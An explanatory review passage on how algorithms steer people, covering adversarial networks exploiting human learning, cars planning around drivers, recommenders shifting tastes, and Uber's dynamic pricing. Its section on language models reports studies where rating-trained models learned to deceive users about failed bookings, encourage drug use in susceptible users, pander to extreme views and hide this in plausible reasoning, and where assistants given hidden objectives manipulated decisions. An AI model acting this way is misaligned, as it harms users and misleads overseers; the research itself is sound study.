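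The adversary works differently from a machine that steers a best responder. The bar machine changes its rule until the position it favours is the best one for the person. The adversary can't make the target square better overall, because each square has exactly 25 rewards. Someone who always clicked the same square would earn 25 cents from either one. Someone who knew the adversary's method could do better by switching to the non-target square just when it was hiding rewards there. The adversary relies on people learning predictably from the rewards they happen to see.

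The adversary also has to be trained on the kind of learner it will face. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but the simulated person chose it only 58% of the time. With the adversary trained on human data, Q-learning chose the target 55% of the time. By contrast, a rule that makes an action the best response works on any learner that has the same payoffs and finds its best response.

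The later paper *Attractor Inversion* fits much smaller networks to people's choices to examine more closely which habits the adversary exploits. It finds that in the choice task the adversary mainly changes how people respond to getting no reward. It also proposes a way to audit reward schedules for covert steering.

In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see what the person did. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among 770 people who saw a random order. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors. Everyone knew the right response, and the adversary made it harder to give without influencing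 their preferences or incentives.

The third task was a trust game over ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. The person profited only if the adversary returned more than a third of it.

An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' total earnings equal, significantly reduced the gap with 155 people.

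The trust game combines both mechanisms. The early repayments were real, so investing was a good response to them. Even a fully informed person would have invested in those rounds, but would have stopped before the repayments fell. The profit-seeking adversary gained from people who expected it to keep behaving as it had, which is a reasonable expectation with most partners.

In both the choice task and the trust game, the adversary did worse with real people than with the simulated person. Some of the difference may come from using different groups for training and testing. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that an adversary can push people into situations that rarely arise in the ordinary task, where the network has little training data and predicts poorly.

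### When people find their best response

Steering through consequences works when people find their best response, whereas Dezfouli's adversary relies on predictable mistakes. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on which of these is more likely. It reports 93,460 choices from 4,673 people, each of whom played 20 different games against other people. Each player had two options in every game. People played each game once and got no feedback until the end, so they had to work out what to do from the payoff table.

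Zhu and colleagues scored theories of behaviour on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the predictions of a neural network trained on the same choices are 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. This score doesn't measure how often people respond optimally, because Nash equilibrium also requires them to predict the other player correctly. People can respond sensibly to what they expect even when their expectations are wrong.

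A model with limited reasoning about the opponent, some dislike of risk and noisy best responses scored 82%. In a noisy best response, people are more likely to choose an option the better it is, but don't always choose the best one. If $EU(A)$ and $EU(B)$ are the values a person expects from two options, the chance of choosing $A$ is

$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,[EU(A)-EU(B)]}}.$$

The number $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the better option. If $A$ is better by 2 units, people choose it 73% of the time when $\eta=0.5$ and 95% when $\eta=1.5$. When Zhu and colleagues let the noise, the depth of reasoning and people's beliefs about others' noise vary from game to game, the score rose to 97%. How well people respond therefore depends a great deal on the game.

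People's choices were noisier when a game required more steps of reasoning or when the two options were hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. People took longer and felt less sure of their choice in games that scored higher on the index, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

These results help explain why the bar task suits steering so well. The person only has to compare the height of the bar at nearby positions, without reasoning about the machine. An extortionate program also makes cooperation the best response, but it reacts a round later and partly at random, so people have to play many rounds before they can tell that cooperating earns them more. This is a reason to keep the person's problem simple when the machine only needs a predictable response.

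### What decides who wins

The answer depends partly on what counts as winning. Hilbe's extortionate strategies outscored the people they played against, but generous strategies would have earned more. If a designer wants the machine to earn a high payoff, the right comparison is with what another strategy would have earned from the same person.

By that standard, machines mostly did well when their designers had allowed for people's reactions in advance and then kept the strategy fixed. The theory of extortion provides a rule that rewards cooperation, and Dezfouli's adversary learned its strategy from thousands of encounters with a simulated person. Most of the algorithms that people exploited revised their behaviour during the game, using past results without considering how their moves would affect the person. People could lead them easily for the same reason that they could lead a fast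 copying machine.

A good strategy wasn't enough for the computer to succeed when people could see its moves and thought it might be a person. The extortionate strategy succeeded only when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. Dezfouli's choice task gave people little reason to resist, because an unrewarded click looks like bad luck rather than unfair treatment.

These studies differ in their games, stakes and participants, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. The bar experiments come closer to a controlled test because they changed only the machine's way of adapting, and that change alone determined who led.

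## Robots, cars and assistive devices that influence their users

A machine can steer people by trial and error only where errors do little harm. An autonomous car can't try out different ways of cutting in front of people to see which one makes them brake. Roboticists therefore usually give the machine a model of the person so that it can predict their response. Much of this research aims to help the person being steered, or at least to improve traffic.

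### A car that plans around the other driver

Autonomous cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way, so they drive defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that also accounts for how other drivers will respond to the car.

They first recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. (A reward function is like a cost function, except that larger numbers are better.) Write $u_R$ for the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, $u_H$ for the driver's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ for their rewards. The planner then solves

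$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

For each candidate plan, the car's planner computes the driver's best response, and it looks for the plan that scores highest given that response. The car carries out only the first step and then plans again. Sadigh and colleagues assume that over such a short time the driver can tell what the car is about to do.

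The planner improves its plan gradually, so it has to know how the driver's best response shifts when the plan changes slightly. At a best response the slope of the driver's reward is zero, and it must stay zero as the plan changes. This gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

In the bar game the same formula gives $\tfrac13$, which is the slope of the person's best-response line.

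The planner treats the car as a leader that commits to actions rather than to a rule. A car that has already pulled into someone's lane can't easily undo the move, so its commitment is more believable than the bar machine's commitment to a number.

To test the planner on people, Sadigh and colleagues added a term to the car's reward for having a particular effect on the driver. The manoeuvres in the table all came from the optimisation rather than being programmed.

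| Effect that the added term rewarded | What the car did | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes slowly | Merged in front of them | Slowed down |
| The driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the free lane |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often |

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All three effects were significant (P < 0.0001) relative to a car rewarded only for speed and avoiding collisions. The test statistics were F(1, 160) = 228.54 for speed, F(2, 227) = 55.58 for sideways position and χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 for crossing first.

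These numbers indicate that the effects were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure the size of the effects. The 160 and 227 also reflect repeated measurements of the same ten people, so they provide little information about how much drivers differ. Real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. Nearly any theory of driving predicts that people brake when a car cuts in. The study is therefore better evidence that the planner finds effective manoeuvres than that drivers maximise the reward function it assumes.

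In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) relaxed the crude assumption that all drivers share a single reward function. Their car can probe a driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection, and use the reaction to estimate the person's driving style or attentiveness. This worked significantly better than passive observation.

Whether the driver benefits depends on the car's reward. In the simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish car merges into a small gap and forces the driver to brake. When the researchers gave more weight to courtesy, the car left a larger gap or merged behind the driver, so the driver could keep their speed. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the same leader-and-follower method to make road use more efficient, and acknowledges that optimising the car's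 reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. The benefit there goes to traffic as a whole, and the driver who changes lanes might not share in it.

### Learning influence from recorded play

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studies people who could do better but don't know how, unlike a driver who responds sensibly by braking for the car in front. It uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks fill a pot with three ingredients, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. The researchers changed the scoring so that in one kitchen a soup counted double if the software's human partner delivered it, and in others if it contained only tomatoes. A partner who plays by the ordinary scoring treats all soups alike, so the software can earn the bonus reliably only by changing what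 the partner does.

The software used offline reinforcement learning, which means it learned from recordings of people playing with each other, without practising on people or in a simulator. For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games under the ordinary rules and five in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters. The software learned a strategy that appears nowhere in the recordings. It put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup.

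The method estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation. In some recordings, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In others, a player finds a plate nearby, picks it up and serves a soup. Suppose a soup is worth 20 points and half the players with a plate beside them deliver one. A plate beside the partner is then worth about 10 points, and so is putting it there, even if that action led to nothing in the game where it occurred. The software can therefore join the start of one game to the end of another.

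In the second experiment, the software also estimated what its partner was trying to do from the last few moments of play. It learned to stand between the partner and the onions when the partner was heading for them, and to return to its own work once the partner turned towards the tomatoes. This response rule is much like the bar machine's. If the partner values all soups equally, tomatoes are the quicker choice when the onions are blocked, and a partner who goes straight for the tomatoes is never blocked. Blocking should therefore also work on a partner who plays perfectly by the ordinary scoring, although Hong and colleagues set out to influence people who play suboptimally.

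Ten new people then played with the software, in 30 games for each method and kitchen. In the first experiment, the software scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players and a program trained in simulated play. In the second, the version that estimated the partner's strategy did best. To find out why, Hong and colleagues replaced the people with a script that always fetched onions. All the methods scored about the same with the script, which suggests that the advantage with real people came from changing their behaviour.

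Reported rewards were also much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because a pair must cook a soup before delivering it, so rewards would probably rise somewhat anyway. The influence carried over to new people, but only within one game, with about three plays per person for each method and kitchen.

### When people adapt back

An autonomous car may influence a driver the first few times it cuts in front of them, but after that the driver may speed up to close the gap or overtake. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with a drone, a robot arm and a car in which robots using existing methods influenced people at first, but participants learned to avoid or ignore them.

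In the bar experiments, by contrast, people moved closer to the machine's optimum over the session because the machine's rule gradually made that position their best response. The car plans its manoeuvre as if the driver will treat that manoeuvre as fixed, but it also replans in response to the driver. A driver who discovers that speeding up early makes the car abandon the merge therefore becomes the leader.

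Sagheb and colleagues trace the problem to robots that model a person as always reacting in the same way. In their framework, the person has a strategy that the robot can't observe and that changes in response to the robot's actions. The robot assigns probabilities to what the current strategy is and how it changes, updates them during the interaction, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. An exact solution is practical only for small problems, so larger ones need approximations. In studies of 11 people with a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, the new method maintained influence better than earlier ones over more than 25 interactions.

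Their definition of influence requires the robot to change the person's strategy and gain from the change, but the person doesn't have to gain. The forerunner of this work, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), had a car try to slow simulated drivers down over 100 encounters. It found that the car did this better when it was deliberately unpredictable, because drivers can't exploit a pattern they can't learn. But this approach gives up the benefit of a stable rule, and people wouldn't normally want a real car to be unpredictable.

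When both sides want the same thing, an early commitment can stop them from endlessly adjusting to each other. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) first trained simulated humans to cook with robots that followed fixed strategies. The simulated humans learned to wait until they could tell what the robot was making. A new robot trained with these partners then learned to commit to a recipe first. With eight unfamiliar simulated partners, the new robot succeeded in 90% of games, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. Robots trained in other ways kept switching between recipes. Nobody has yet tested this robot with people, who may be less willing to wait.

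### Devices that learn while their users learn

Someone who controls a cursor or an artificial limb with muscle or brain signals depends on a decoder, a program that translates the signals into movement. The user learns which signals work, while the decoder adjusts to the signals the user produces. Engineers call this co-adaptation. It can spare users a long and tiring period of learning, but the user and the decoder each change what the other has to learn.

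*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) measures how efficiently a user and an interface work together by the share of the user's signal that gets through to the device. Suppose a user's movement has a strength of 3 in one direction and 4 in another, and the interface reads only the first direction. The share, calculated from squared strengths, is $3^2/(3^2+4^2)$, or 36%. It rises to 100% if the user moves only in the first direction, or if the interface switches to reading the direction of the user's original movement. If both make these changes at once, they swap directions and the share is 36% again. If each turns halfway toward the other, their directions match and the share is 100%.

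How fast each side learns therefore matters a great deal. De Santis simulated different combinations of learning speeds and found that co-adaptation did better than leaving all the learning to the user. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tested similar questions on people, who used muscle signals to make a cursor follow a target. Madduri modelled the user and the decoder as players in a game, each with its own cost function, and found that the decoder's learning rate could disrupt co-adaptation. Penalizing the decoder's "effort" changed how much effort users made but not how well they followed the target, so tracking scores alone would not reveal this influence.

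### An exoskeleton that estimates its wearer's cost

In Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, the machine is a motorised frame attached to the wrist. The wearer bends the wrist up and down to follow a moving target on a screen while the frame carries a 1 kg load. Write $e$ for the error in position, $v$ for the error in velocity, and $u_H$ and $u_R$ for the turning forces that the person and the robot apply. The model assumes that over the next 1.5 seconds the person minimises

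$$\tfrac12\int\left(\theta_1e^2+\theta_2v^2+u_H^2\right)dt$$

and the robot minimises

$$\tfrac12\int\left(30e^2+0.1v^2+(1.5-\lambda)u_R^2+(0.5+\lambda)u_H^2\right)dt.$$

The assistance setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the robot's effort counts three times as much as the person's in the objective the robot minimizes, and at 1 the person's effort counts three times as much as the robot's. The weight $\theta_1$ describes how much the person cares about position errors compared with effort. The robot isn't given this weight, so it estimates it by finding the value that best explains the force the person applied over the last quarter of a second. It then solves the game for a Nash equilibrium, applies the first moment of its own part of the solution and repeats the process up to 100 times a second.

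In the first experiment, ten people spent one minute following the target and one minute relaxing, in both orders. When they were active, the estimate of $\theta_1$ rose to a steady level within about 15 seconds. When they relaxed, it quickly dropped to almost zero and stayed there. With a weight of zero on errors, the model predicts no force from the person, and the robot plans to do the work alone.

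This shows that the robot can detect whether someone is taking part, but not that it can detect what they want. The participants were following an on-screen instruction to relax, and the screen no longer showed a target. A patient who badly wanted to follow the target but lacked the strength could produce a similarly low estimate. Hafs and colleagues tested only healthy young adults and say that impaired users still need study.

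Another 20 people used the device without being told to be active or passive. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, they used less force and followed the target more accurately than without assistance, but they didn't leave everything to the robot. About 74% of the variation in the estimated weights was between people and 26% within the same person, so the robot was detecting fairly stable individual differences.

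When Hafs and colleagues raised $\lambda$, people did less and the robot did more, while position errors hardly changed. At $\lambda=1$, the differences between individuals no longer matched those at lower settings. The researchers interpret this as behaviour becoming more uniform as the robot took the lead.

They regard these results as compelling evidence that people interact in the way game theory describes. The evidence is weaker than that, since many theories predict that people will work less when someone helps them. There is also an awkward detail. If people had fixed costs and the model were right, $\lambda$ would change their force but leave $\theta_1$ alone, because the model already accounts for the robot's help. In fact the estimated $\theta_1$ fell as $\lambda$ rose. Either people cared less about errors when they had more help, or the model doesn't fully describe how they respond.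 (It also tended to underestimate how much force they used.)

### What carries over

These studies extend the laboratory results to steering wheels, muscles and moving limbs, where responding takes physical effort. Some also last longer. The 20 people in the later exoskeleton experiments spent about half an hour following the target, and the people in the studies by Sagheb and colleagues had time to change their minds about the robot. But most of the human studies described here are small, with 10 to 20 people.

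The machine and the person also mostly had similar objectives. Reducing error serves both an exoskeleton's objective and its wearer's, so the experiments can't show whether people would resist a device that worked against them. The driving studies come closer to a conflict, but participants in a simulator face no real consequences for braking, such as arriving late for work.

Most of these machines also rely on an explicit model of the person, but the bar machine steered people without one. A model lets a car predict how someone will respond before it risks a collision, but the influence may fail if the person changes and the model is not updated.

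## AI systems trained on how people respond

The bar machine and the autonomous cars influenced people because researchers designed them to. Ordinary training can also produce influence that nobody designed. A company that trains software to win clicks or good ratings usually hopes the software will suit its users better, but clicks and ratings also go up if the users change to suit the software.

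### A worse first step for a more profitable user

A recommender system is software that picks what a website shows next. Suppose one makes two recommendations to each user and scores a point for every click. A new user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political one. But seeing one political video, even without clicking on it, makes them want more and raises the chance that they click on the next one to 90%.

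| Recommendations | Clicks from the first | Clicks from the second | Total | Total if tastes had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooking, politics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Politics, cooking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Politics, politics | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A myopic system, which maximises clicks on the current recommendation, shows cooking twice. A far-sighted system, which maximises total clicks over both steps, shows politics twice. It gets 0.2 fewer clicks than the myopic system in the first step and 0.4 more in the second.

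Designers usually give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. If a click in the second step counts $\gamma$ times as much as one in the first, politics pays when

$$0.3+0.9\gamma>0.5+0.5\gamma,$$

which means whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. A setting that looks purely technical therefore determines whether it pays to change the user. Nobody has to tell the system that tastes can change, because it can learn from experience that people click on political videos more often after they have seen one.

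The user in this example clicks on whatever appeals to them at the time, which is sensible given their current tastes. But unlike the bar machine, this recommender changes what the user wants. The plan that gets the most clicks is the worst of the four when judged by the user's original tastes.

### Simulated recommenders

Scoring only the current step doesn't always remove the incentive, though in principle it should. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they later receive, for example by changing what users like. They tested whether a program trained only on its immediate reward would learn to give up some reward now for more later.

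Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing the political video first, and a myopic program should defect because it considers only the current reward.

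With standard training, the programs almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. Copies that had been cooperating tended to score better when the method compared them, so cooperation spread.

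Q-learning could fail the test without a population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it mostly recorded a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. This made cooperating look better, even though defecting gives a higher immediate reward after the same previous move.

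Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site whose recommender is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. Showing a topic makes users more interested in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and the mix of users faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the model, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can amplify them.

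*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender designed to be far-sighted. It recommends 30 political articles to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

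The recommender, trained with Q-learning, learned a three-stage plan. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter finding out the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they already liked, since it couldn't polarise them. It also followed this plan with simulated users it hadn't been trained on.

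Such a detour can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. In the simulation, the chance of a click can rise to 75% at most. If opposing articles raised it that far, the recommender could use 16 of its 30 recommendations on them and still get slightly more than 12 clicks on average.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compare a recommender with one trained the same way in a setting where recommendations can't change users. If the two make different recommendations in at least one situation, the original recommender exploits user tampering. This definition doesn't require attributing intentions to software. It is easy to apply in a simulation, where researchers can switch off the effect on users, but very hard on a real platform.

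Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy in a problem this small. The result therefore shows that tampering is the best strategy in a world where it works, but not that a commercial recommender would find it. A crude strategy that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best earned similar rewards. They see this as a sign that safer strategies can compete, although the crude strategy also polarises users a little because it shows them about three opposing articles by chance.

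*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic and far-sighted recommenders. The simulated users behave more predictably with some tastes than with others, and this predictability makes them easier to engage. The researchers scored the same recommendations by three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Far-sighted recommender |
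|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon reduces this influence but doesn't eliminate it.

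Whether these users are worse off depends on which row is used to judge their welfare. The first row measures engagement, which in this model is also the value users get from recommendations when they see them. Users adapt partly for their own benefit, moving towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. The third row is meant as a neutral standard, but a feed of random items only roughly approximates life without a recommender.

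Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, which may not happen in real settings. The same caution applies to the other two simulations. They show that training can find a way to meet the system's objective by changing users' tastes, if one exists, but how far real people's tastes move is an empirical question.

### Language models trained on user ratings

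Chatbots collect a different kind of feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on such ratings. They used the same model to play the users, but in one setting GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, gave the ratings. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

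The safety-trained model was mostly harmless at first, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails, which the user can't see | No mention of the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
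| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Many people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which only "gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful replies. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned better ratings than encouraging everyone, because the other 98% would have rated encouragement poorly.

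The model could use background information to identify the gameable users. In the main version, this information described them as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that description. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's average scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before, so the tests didn't reveal the problem.

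Only part of this matches the two-step example. The conversations about temptations and politics lasted one turn, so the model learned to please users as they were and couldn't gain by changing what they did later. The third setting is closer to the example, because the model's first reply affected what the user did next, which in turn affected the later rating. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since its users enjoy the harmful action and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the model was not clearly more harmful than with one or two turns. The evidence that language models learn to pander to users is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn to change users in ways that lead to higher ratings.

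When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it on any such reasoning. People who read a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions could easily miss this kind of manipulation.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models from several developers on versions of three of these settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users, then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that the difference was greater in every larger model than in every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse.

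In conversations about temptations, larger models exploited gameable users less (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84). They exploited these users more when the conversation was about trying something harmful (+0.81) or politics (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues varied the settings to find out why, and traced the reversal to features such as the model's role and how openly the prompt identified gameable users. In the temptation setting, the model was a therapist and the prompt described the user's character. In the other two, it was a general chatbot and had to infer what the user wanted from how they wrote, which larger models may do better.

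In the therapy setting, the larger models also learned a harmless way to earn high ratings. The simulated users rated the whole reply, so a warm and personal tone could please them without encouraging them to give in. A model therefore need not learn to exploit users who reward exploitation, if another kind of reply earns equally high ratings.

The training method also matters. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, Williams's method collected 160 replies at a time and trained the model on the ten best and ten worst. If one reply in a hundred were harmful and got top ratings, a batch would contain one or two of them, which on average would be more than a tenth of the replies that training reinforces. The newer study instead compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model mainly learned from replies it already gave fairly often. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a model's earlier safety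 training therefore offers some protection, but that methods using replies the model wouldn't normally give can bypass it.

The 2026 study confirms that training on ratings can produce selective harm in several families of models and with a different algorithm. It also changes the earlier picture, because neither larger nor smaller models were consistently safer. But all 11 models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the users were still simulated. The study doesn't show how the much larger models that companies released in 2026 would respond to the same training.

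### Assistants with a hidden objective

Simulated users can't show how real people react to a system with a misaligned goal. Experimenters can test those reactions by writing the goal into an assistant's instructions, without waiting for training to produce such a system.

The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and one had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics. Each person made three hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. For example, someone choosing a fitness tracker saw one option that met the stated needs and budget. The others were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one whose subscription would eventually exceed the budget. People rated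 the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% and 62.3% instead of 61.4%, but the effect is large with either set of figures. Other percentages in the paper imply that 40 people discussed purchases with the neutral assistant and 38 with the assistant that had only the hidden objective, so the discrepancies amount to nine of 120 decisions for the neutral assistant and one of 114 for the other.

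The list of tactics did not lead to more harmful decisions, but it may have made people more suspicious. In the purchase groups, 11 of 38 people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the tactics, compared with 5 of 38 when it had only the objective and none with the neutral assistant. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. Most people in all three groups still found the assistant helpful.

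Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary customer, and their decisions had no consequences for them, so they had little reason to check what the assistant told them or to resist it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of trials that asked people to act on their decisions. Nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion, either talked to the model for at least five turns or read static information cards, and then gave their opinion again. Afterwards, they could commit themselves in principle and commit money.

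Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both versions of the conversation. In one version, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't mention these techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but results differed between subjects and between countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

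The two experiments measure different effects because they use different comparisons. GPT-4o with a hidden objective was compared with a neutral GPT-4o, which isolates the effect of the objective. Gemini was compared with cards that also favoured one side, so the result shows what conversation adds to one-sided information. Akbulut and colleagues also count any change in belief or behaviour as success, even if a sound argument caused it. They cite earlier large experiments in which the factual richness of a model's replies persuaded people more than personalisation did.

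These trials show that an assistant with a misaligned goal can influence people, but they don't test whether a machine can control someone who responds optimally. The assistants influenced what people believed or wanted without changing the options. The fitness tracker with hidden subscription costs was still a bad choice after the conversation, and a person who compared the descriptions carefully could have rejected it. In the bar task, choosing carefully doesn't protect participants from being steered.

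An assistant that controlled something its user needed could steer that user by attaching consequences to their choices. For example, it might do thorough work for people who keep a subscription and poor work for those who say they plan to cancel. Keeping the subscription could then be the best choice even for someone who understood what the assistant was doing. Testing this would require an assistant that adjusts its help to what people do, and participants with enough at stake to look for their best response.

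## Deployed platforms and assistants

Ride-hailing companies already use software to choose which jobs to offer a driver and set what each job pays. Drivers choose when to work, where to wait and which offers to take. If the software adjusts its offers in response to those choices, it resembles the bar machine, except that the driver's income depends on the result.

Judging such a case involves four separate questions: whether people's behaviour changed, whether the operator gained, whether people responded optimally to what they faced, and whether the algorithm learned to produce the effect or something else caused it, such as a designer's decision. In the bar experiments, the researchers could answer all four fairly well because they wrote both cost functions and recorded every mouse movement. On a working platform, evidence that people's behaviour changed and the operator profited does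 not show whether people responded optimally or whether the algorithm learned to produce the effect.

### Uber's pay in the UK

Uber originally set UK fares by distance and time and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and the rest of the UK seems to have followed by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on where and when the trip takes place, how likely either person is to cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers see their pay for a trip before they accept it, but not the passenger's fare, and Uber bars them from asking.

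Drivers' pay depends partly on a prediction of what they will do. In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on matching trips and prices to individual drivers, using their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us".

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change using records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, using their legal right in the UK to a copy of the data a company holds about them.

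| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

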